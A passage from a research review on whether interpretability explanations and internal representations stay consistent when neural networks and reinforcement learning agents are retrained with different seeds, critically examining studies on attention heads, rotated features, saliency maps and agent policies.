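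Redundancy might explain the difference between layers, though prompt length cannot. Heads in the early and late layers resembled the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle were more distinctive. When a layer has many similar heads, each is easy to match with a head in another run, and several may match the same one. A layer can therefore score near 1 because its heads are all alike, even if each head doesn't have its own counterpart. A high score also doesn't show that matched heads copy the same information, because the table records only where each head attends.

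Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version of the optimiser that shrinks the weights separately at each step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and in all the attention-only models. The models' predictions stayed about as good. This fits the earlier result that linear autoencoders converged reliably only with a penalty on large weights. A developer can therefore make retrained models more alike internally without an obvious loss in performance.

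Unstable heads still contributed to the networks' output. Removing one tended to do more damage, relative to other heads in the same layer, in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Bali and colleagues also compared the *residual stream*, the running total of activity that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They found it consistently more stable than the heads. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine of two attention tables. These measures have different scales and chance levels, so the size of the gap means little. The result does suggest that networks can have similar overall activity while distributing the computation differently among their heads.

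### Features up to a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) makes the stronger claim that retrained transformers compute the same function and that their residual streams differ by a random rotation of coordinates. This is plausible because training on the same data doesn't favour any particular set of directions in advance. Rotations don't affect CKA, but an explanation tied to particular directions, such as a sparse autoencoder's features, does not carry over from one network to another.

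McCann tested this at two scales. The smaller network has about 104,000 parameters and checks whether brackets in a sequence are correctly nested. Five runs shared their input and output weights, and another five shared no weights. The larger network is Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters and nine publicly available seeds, each trained independently.

The main test applies a sparse autoencoder trained on one network to another network's activity on the same inputs. The score is the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. McCann then finds the rotation that brings the second network's activity closest to the first's, and repeats the test. A second score is the correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks.

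| Test | Network | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Brackets, shared input and output weights | below 0 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Explained variance | Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity | Brackets, shared input and output weights | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Correlation of feature activity | Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

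The ranges cover different points in each network. For the bracket network, the explained variance leaves out the input, where the shared weights make the activity identical. The bracket networks that shared no weights had similar explained variance.

A control in the same paper weakens the evidence from the recovery in explained variance. In the bracket network, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same average and covariance as the real activity. A rotation that only aligned the overall spread of the activity could therefore score nearly as high, even if the individual features did not match.

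The correlations are a better test of shared features, and the rotation only partly restored them. In Pythia, 15 to 51 per cent of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5 after the rotation. McCann acknowledges that rotation does not explain all of the difference between seeds. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a rotation accounts for a substantial part of it.

Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and compared their features without any rotation. At intermediate layers, nearly all the features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. If the seeds' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions should be about 0.16. The match is also suspiciously good compared with the noise floor for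 one unchanged Pythia model, although Paulo and Belrose measured that floor by a stricter rule. One possible cause is that the autoencoders began with the same random weights and their directions changed little in training.

The bracket networks' components did not match. McCann aligned the networks that shared input and output weights, matching the order of their heads, and used the effect of disabling each of ten components in one network to predict the effect in another. Predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks' outputs were almost identical.

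McCann also concludes that rotation would let *steering vectors*, directions added to a network's activity to change its behaviour, work across seeds. However, the steering experiments used only unrotated vectors. In Pythia, all three vectors disturbed the other seeds' outputs more than those of the network they came from. This shows that unrotated vectors are unreliable across seeds, but it doesn't show that rotation would fix them.

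### More tasks and more similar representations

When Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic hypothesis, they suggested that training that constrains networks more might make their features more similar, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with transformers that answered questions about 5,075 cities. The models received only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. In seven tasks, they had to give geometric facts, such as the distance between two cities or the area of a triangle.

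Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. For example, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, while the angle task produced something closer to a map. CKA varied substantially even between models trained on the same task with different seeds. Models trained on two or three tasks were more alike, even when they had no task in common, and their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Single-task models were also accurate, except on one task that no model could learn when trained on it alone, so poor performance does not explain the difference.

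This is evidence that features converge up to a change of coordinates, but most of it concerns models trained on different tasks. The result for models trained alike, which is reported only briefly, is that training on more tasks also reduced the variation between seeds, with three seeds for each combination. This agrees with the XOR experiments, where training on several logic gates left fewer valid explanations, up to a point. Models with a high CKA may still place neighbouring cities differently. Park's experiment also doesn't test whether the models use the same heads or the same algorithm to calculate a distance.

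### Identical settings and opposite maps

A method that assumes fixed coordinates can make similar networks look contradictory. Vision transformers divide an image into small patches and classify it using an additional *class token* that collects information from the patches. *Patch decoding*, a popular way to explain these networks, applies the final classification step to each patch separately. If the image shows an elephant, one expects the patches on the elephant to have the highest elephant scores.

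Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli showed in *The Explainability Illusion* (October 2026) that this expectation often fails. They called a model aligned if the object scored higher than the background in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it did so in less than one third, and unexplainable if the share was in between. Most of the published image classifiers they tested were aligned, but some accurate ones were inverted, as were all the models trained to match images with captions. Those models differ in their training methods, so the results are little evidence of how changing the seed affects explanations.

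For a controlled test, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial images, each with a patterned square on a noisy background. They used 147 combinations of settings with three seeds each. The relative strength of the square and the background made some outcomes more likely but did not determine them. In at least one combination, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted, and one unexplainable model. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well.

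They also proved that such differences need not affect the output. In a simplified transformer, a number α in the weights can take any positive value, or any value of −1 or below, without changing the output for any image. If α is positive, the object scores higher than the background on average. If α is −1 or below, the object scores lower. As α becomes very large in either direction, the gap between the two scores shrinks to zero. Training that depends only on the output therefore cannot favour one of these maps over another.

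In the simplified model, the opposite maps do not reflect different algorithms. An inverted map still separates the object from the background on average, and a reader who knew that the sign was reversed could use it. The maps disagree because each patch is read in the coordinates of the class token, much as features fail to carry over between language models unless they are rotated. It is less clear whether the same holds for the trained transformers, because the proof covers only one layer and one-dimensional images. Schaffer and colleagues show the seeds side by side for eight of their combinations, so their experiment shows that identical settings can produce opposite maps, but not how often they do.

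## Explanations across retrained reinforcement learning agents

Classifiers that differ only in their seed learn from the same examples, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its own by acting. A small early difference between two runs can therefore change what each agent experiences later, and eventually what it does. If explanations of two agents trained alike differ, both may be correct because the agents behave differently.

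Few studies directly compare explanations across retrained agents. Saliency maps show how strongly each part of an image affects an agent's output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers usually make these maps for a single agent and inspect them by eye. It found only two earlier studies that analysed them quantitatively and systematically.

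### Different seeds, different behaviour

In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole. Policies trained with different seeds could behave very differently. Some learned to reorient the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation, but it requires precise timing and an accurate gripper, so it is prone to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added noise to their actions in simulation and kept the policy that still succeeded most often. They found that success under noise correlates well with success on the real robot, but they gave no number for the correlation.

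A correct set of rules for a policy that lets go of the peg in mid-air would include a condition for letting go. The rules for a policy that keeps hold of the peg would have no such condition. A large semantic distance between the two rule sets would then be accurate, and a better explanation method would not remove it.

Agents can also behave alike in training and differ only in new situations. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this in agents trained with different seeds. An agent's apparent preference for shape depended on which colour channel (red, green or blue) its network happened to use to detect the goal. Someone who inferred a reward function from such an agent's choices might conclude that it values shape, while someone who described its mechanism would mention a colour detector.

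A study of explanations should therefore also measure how much the agents' behaviour differs. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For pairs of policies from separate runs, it averages the difference between their action probabilities over the states that policies trained this way tend to visit. The difference is usually a *KL divergence*, which is 0 for identical probabilities and has no upper limit.

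The same paper presents QED, a method for making runs more alike. QED makes a policy choose more randomly wherever its estimates of the actions' values are unreliable. Its proof covers policies that choose an action with probability proportional to exp(value/α), where α sets the amount of randomness. If the value estimates of two runs differ by at most Δ in some state, and both runs use α = Δ/κ there, the divergence between their policies is at most 2κ. A run has no access to the other run's estimates, so QED trains two value networks within each run and uses their disagreement in place of Δ.

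On 18 simulated control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of their returns by about half, with similar performance. However, divergence also falls when policies become noisier, even if their preferred actions stay just as far apart. If two policies add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to preferred actions a distance d apart, their divergence is d²/(2σ²), so making both ten times noisier would reduce it a hundredfold. Hussing and colleagues also show that the movements of a simulated running robot became more alike across three runs, which is more direct evidence of similar behaviour.

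### Finding the states where two agents disagree

An average divergence does not tell anyone where two agents differ. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don’t Think So*, describe a way to find these states and show them to people:

1. Let one agent, the leader, act in the environment, and ask the other agent in each state what it would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, save the state and let each agent continue from it for a fixed number of steps.
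3. Return to the saved state and continue with the leader.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with the roles swapped, because the leader determines which states come up.

This can produce thousands of disagreements, so the method ranks them by importance. It rescales each agent's value estimates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two agents' estimates for each of the two final states. The importance is the difference between the two sums. If both agents rate one final state at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the importance is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. If one car overtakes on the left and another on the right, and both end up in the same place, the importance is 0.

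Amitai and Amir showed 74 people clips of agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. One group saw the most important disagreements between two agents, and the other saw clips chosen for each agent separately. The first group identified the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs of agents. Some people in the second group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its clips showed the frog leaping back and forth between logs. Clips of disagreements had a less consistent advantage in a second test with driving agents. The agents in both tests differed in training time, perception or rewards, so the results show that clips of disagreements can reveal differences, but not how much agents differ when only the seed changes.

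Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did compare agents trained with the same rewards for the same number of steps. They wanted to separate differences in preference from differences in ability. A disagreement counts as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents are confident, meaning that their average confidence is above 0.8. An agent's confidence is the largest of the probabilities obtained by applying the softmax function to its action values.
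- Their estimates of the current state's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than 0.1.
- After each agent has followed its own policy for ten steps, their estimates of the states they have reached also differ by less than 0.1.

The task was to merge into a lane next to another car. A cautious agent merges behind the car, and a bolder one speeds up and merges in front. The researchers trained agents with four different rewards for making progress. For each reward, they compared two agents trained alike over 1,000 episodes, and also compared one of them with a cautious agent:

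| Reward for progress | Trained alike: disagreements | Of preference | Against the cautious agent: disagreements | Of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,910 | 0 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 1,843 | 0 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,756 | 927 |

Agents trained alike often chose different actions, but by this test they never differed in preference. The agent with the lowest reward for progress and the cautious agent also did not differ in preference, and both merged behind the other car. The total number of disagreements would have been a misleading measure of difference in preference, because one pair trained alike had more disagreements (2,910) than any of the three pairs that differed in preference.

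The zeros are weaker evidence than one would expect from 1,000 episodes. Two of the counts are exactly 2,000, or two per episode, so the episodes may have been nearly identical and covered only a few distinct situations. The confidence condition also depends on the scale of the rewards. If there are five actions and the other four are tied, the best one needs a lead of only about 2.8 to reach a confidence of 0.8, while the reward for a successful merge is 1,000. Doubling all the rewards would double every lead, so a disagreement could start to count as one of preference even though neither policy had changed.

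Agents can also differ in "preference" here without having different rewards. A robot that drops the peg and one that keeps hold of it, both trained with the same rewards, could have high confidence and equal estimates of their prospects, and would then meet all three conditions.

### One hundred taxis and one expert

Gross and colleagues compared explanations only among agents verified to behave identically. They first computed an optimal policy for completing five taxi jobs without running out of fuel. They then recorded its action in every state and trained 100 networks, each with a different seed, to reproduce those actions, a method called *behavioural cloning*.

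The 100 policies fell into ten groups when compared on every reachable state and transition, and policies in the same group behaved identically. The 82 policies in the largest group always completed the five jobs. The other 18 failed at least some of the time.

The researchers ranked the ten inputs by importance for each of the 82 policies and found that the rankings differed between policies. They conclude that the Rashomon effect exists in sequential decision-making. Any difference is enough under their definition, including a swap between the two least important inputs.

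The paper lists only rankings that at least two policies share. It lists nine, covering 21 of the 82 policies that behave identically. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 policies has its own ranking, which would make 70 different rankings in total.

The printed rankings are very similar, however. Spearman's formula gives the following correlations for some of the pairs:

| Policies | Sum of squared rank differences | Rank correlation |
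|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 15 and 17 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 15 and 41 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 15 and 1 | 18 | 0.89 |
| 4 and 14 | 24 | 0.85 |

The last pair has the lowest correlation. Over all 36 pairs of printed rankings, the correlation averages 0.94, compared with 0 expected by chance. All nine rankings have the same top five inputs, which two random rankings would share only once in 252 cases. The rankings differ only in the order of fuel and the taxi's two coordinates, which take second to fourth place, and in the order of the bottom five inputs.

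This average probably overstates the agreement among all 82 policies, because a ranking that several networks share is likely to be typical, and the rankings that occurred only once could be much further apart. The paper also gives no scores, so readers cannot tell whether the inputs that changed places were nearly tied.

The control for behaviour is also incomplete. The researchers verified that the policies choose identical actions in the states they can reach, but computed the rankings over all the states in the expert's data. The policies may choose different actions in states they never reach, which could account for some of the difference between their rankings. Computing the rankings over only the reachable states would remove this problem.

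High agreement does not make these rankings good explanations either. The top input in all nine rankings is whether the episode has finished. That input should have the same value whenever the taxi still has a move to choose, so it cannot explain why the taxi chose one move over another, although its gradient can still be large.

Finally, the networks learned from an expert's answers, not by trial and error. All 100 had the same target action in every state, whereas agents that learn from rewards collect different data and can learn different strategies. The experiment shows that identical behaviour does not guarantee identical rankings, but it does not measure how much rankings vary between agents trained by reinforcement learning.

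### When the taxis had more jobs to do

Gross and colleagues then tested five of the identically behaving policies on longer tasks. These were their probabilities of completing all the jobs:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

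The number of completed jobs is one of the network's inputs. In the original task, the episode ended after the fifth job, so no network had learned what to do after completing five jobs. The training data did not determine what the networks would do there, and different seeds led to different actions.

The researchers take this as evidence that the internal differences have practical consequences. The policies receive the same inputs, so some internal difference must be responsible. But the paper does not test whether the feature rankings reveal that difference, for example by checking whether policies with less similar rankings diverge more.

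The published numbers allow a very small check, if the policies have the same labels in both of the paper's tables. The rankings for policies 4 and 5 correlate at 0.99, but their chances of completing seven jobs are 0.176 and 0.94. The rankings for policies 1 and 4 correlate at only 0.87, yet their chances are 0 and 0.176. The pair with more similar rankings therefore differed more in performance. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but all 3,321 pairs of the 82 policies could be tested without new training. Policies with identical rankings, such as 15 and 50, would be a useful control. If they also diverge on longer tasks, the ranking misses at least some of the differences that matter.

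Combining the five policies helped. A majority vote completed seven jobs with certainty but always failed to complete eight. The researchers also allowed any action that at least one of the five policies would choose, and found that some sequence of allowed actions completed all ten jobs. This is a best case, because it still requires a way to pick the right action at each step. But it shows that the policies' mistakes differed enough for a correct action to remain available. The search for this sequence covered 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

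### Attributions of agents trained by reward

An older study, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), directly compares seeds for agents that did learn from rewards. It also compares these agents, which played Atari video games, with expert human players. The agents learned with PPO, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. To make a saliency map, the researchers blurred one small part of the screen at a time and measured how much activity in the network's last layer changed. A model trained on eye-tracking data predicted where a human expert would look.

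Before comparing the agents with people, researchers checked that retraining gave similar maps. They trained five agents with different seeds on each of six games and made maps for the same 100 images per game. The average correlation between two agents' maps was 0.924. The agents' maps correlated much less with the human maps, at 0.320 after training and 0.170 before.

Using the same images for all the agents was a good choice because it prevents differences in play from changing the inputs. But the correlation expected by chance is probably well above 0. Blurring a plain background leaves it unchanged, so every network gives those areas a score of 0, and even unrelated networks will agree there. The correlation between maps from untrained networks with different seeds would have been a suitable baseline, but the paper does not report it. The study also did not check whether the agents chose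 the same actions.

Changing a training setting could visibly alter the maps. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, agents trained with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while those trained with 0.9999, which gives distant rewards far more weight, focused on the number of lives left. This difference is reasonable, since losing a life matters mostly in the long run.

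The maps became more like the human ones as the agents' scores improved, but resembling human attention doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' maps were closer to human attention just before the agents lost a life than at other times. In one example, an agent attended to the approaching ghost, as a person would, and still ran into it.

A more recent study, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026), found less uniform results for policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one customer after another. In gradient attributions from networks trained with different seeds, the most influential location matched only about half the time. The most influential type of constraint, such as vehicle capacity or time windows, matched in about 63 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the design of the network.

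With 50 customers and a depot, two random choices of location would match about 2 per cent of the time, so agreement in half the cases is substantial. The agreement on constraints is harder to judge, because two networks that each relied most on capacity in 90 per cent of their decisions would match at least 81 per cent of the time even if their exceptions were unrelated. Some of the disagreement over locations could also arise because the networks chose different customers, in which case their explanations should differ.

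Afifi also found that the most influential type of constraint depended on the attribution method. For one network design, capacity and demand accounted for about 60 per cent of the total under gradients, while time windows had the largest share under integrated gradients. So explanations of retrained networks can be very similar under each method but differ between methods.

### Different objectives in the same maze

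Agents can perform equally well and still organise their internal activity differently. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained one network with PPO and another with DQN, which learns to estimate the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The two networks had the same architecture except for their output layers, received the same images of a maze, and learned to solve it.

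The researchers asked which states each network represented similarly. In a grid of four squares with the goal at the top right, the square to the left of the goal and the square below it are mirror images. Both are one step from the goal, but the best move is right from the first and up from the second. A network could group these two states because they are mirror images, or it could group states that have the same best action.

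DQN's representations were similar for states with equivalent positions, and PPO's were similar for states with the same best action. Of all pairs of states, 2.4 per cent had equivalent positions and 30 per cent shared a best action. Only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared a best action also had equivalent positions, so overlap between the two groupings does not explain the difference between DQN and PPO.

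DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from data collected with its current policy. To find out which difference mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third kind of agent, Deep SARSA, which estimates returns as DQN does but learns from its current policy like PPO. Its representations followed DQN's pattern, so the learning objective is the more likely cause.

It is less clear whether DQN detects the maze's symmetry itself. Equivalent positions are equally far from the goal, so their states have the same value, and a network that grouped states only by value would look much the same. The researchers found the same contrast in a pole-balancing task and in the video game Pong, although the signal for mirrored states was weaker there.

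These agents were trained with different objectives, and the main maze comparison describes only one network per method, so it does not estimate the variation between seeds. It does show that two competent agents can have a low representational similarity score for a systematic reason. A study of retraining has to keep the learning method fixed, even if several methods reach the same return.

The difference may also affect how well an agent learns another game. After training on one Atari game, DQN usually improved faster on a second, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN did not improve faster when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the symmetry changes. The researchers describe this as a correlation because they did not test whether giving PPO DQN's kind of representation would improve its transfer.

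### Early preferences that sustain themselves

In an agent, behaviour and representation can also reinforce each other. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can keep an agent on a worse policy. The explanation depends on *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere with each other only when they occur together.

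Their example has three features and only two dimensions to store them in. The agent first chooses branch S or branch E. Two features then become active, and the agent has to reproduce their values, losing reward in proportion to its squared errors. The possible pairs are equally likely:

| Branch | Base reward | Pairs of features that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 and 3, or 1 and 2 |

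An agent that always chooses S never sees features 1 and 2 together. The best representation for its data therefore stores them in the same direction and keeps feature 3 separate. With this representation, the agent makes no errors on S, so its return there is 0.

If the agent now tries E, features 1 and 2 occur together half the time. When they do, interference reduces the return by 2 on average, so the expected return is 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The agent would do better to go back to S. If it had always chosen E, it would have stored features 2 and 3 together instead, and its return would have been 0.5.

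Both policies sustain themselves, and the agent's starting preference determines which one it ends up with. In this example, solving the paper's equations gives a threshold of about 0.44 for the probability of choosing E. Below that, the agent drifts towards S even if its representation is always the best possible for its own data.

The researchers then trained neural networks with PPO on the same task. Among networks limited to two dimensions, all 100 that started with a high preference for E ended up choosing it more than half the time, compared with only 4 of the 100 that started with a low preference. The high-preference group also earned more reward on average, and the two groups showed different patterns of interference. With 64 dimensions, there was little interference and every network came to favour E.

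Shi and colleagues set the starting preferences deliberately, so the experiment does not compare agents that differ only in their seed. Within each group, where only chance varied, at least 96 of the 100 networks ended up favouring the same branch. Ordinary retraining would produce both outcomes only if the random starting weights put some agents on each side of the dividing line, and the experiment did not test whether they do.

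The trap complicates any explanation of such an agent. "It avoids E because E gives less reward" is true of the agent with its current representation, but false of the rewards available to an agent that has adapted to E. An agent that chose S and one that chose E would differ in both behaviour and features. Neither difference could be treated as the sole cause of the other, because behaviour and features helped to maintain each other during training.

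Wider experience can help an agent escape this situation. In a version of the task with four stages, Shi and colleagues temporarily let two-dimensional agents start from any stage instead of always from the first. This improved the final return in all 20 paired comparisons. The return also improved in all 20 when they froze the part of the network that forms the representation, so better features cannot account for the whole gain. Similar changes to the training data often helped in larger environments, including a key-and-door puzzle and simulated robots. However, the researchers caution that those gains do not show that superposition was the cause.
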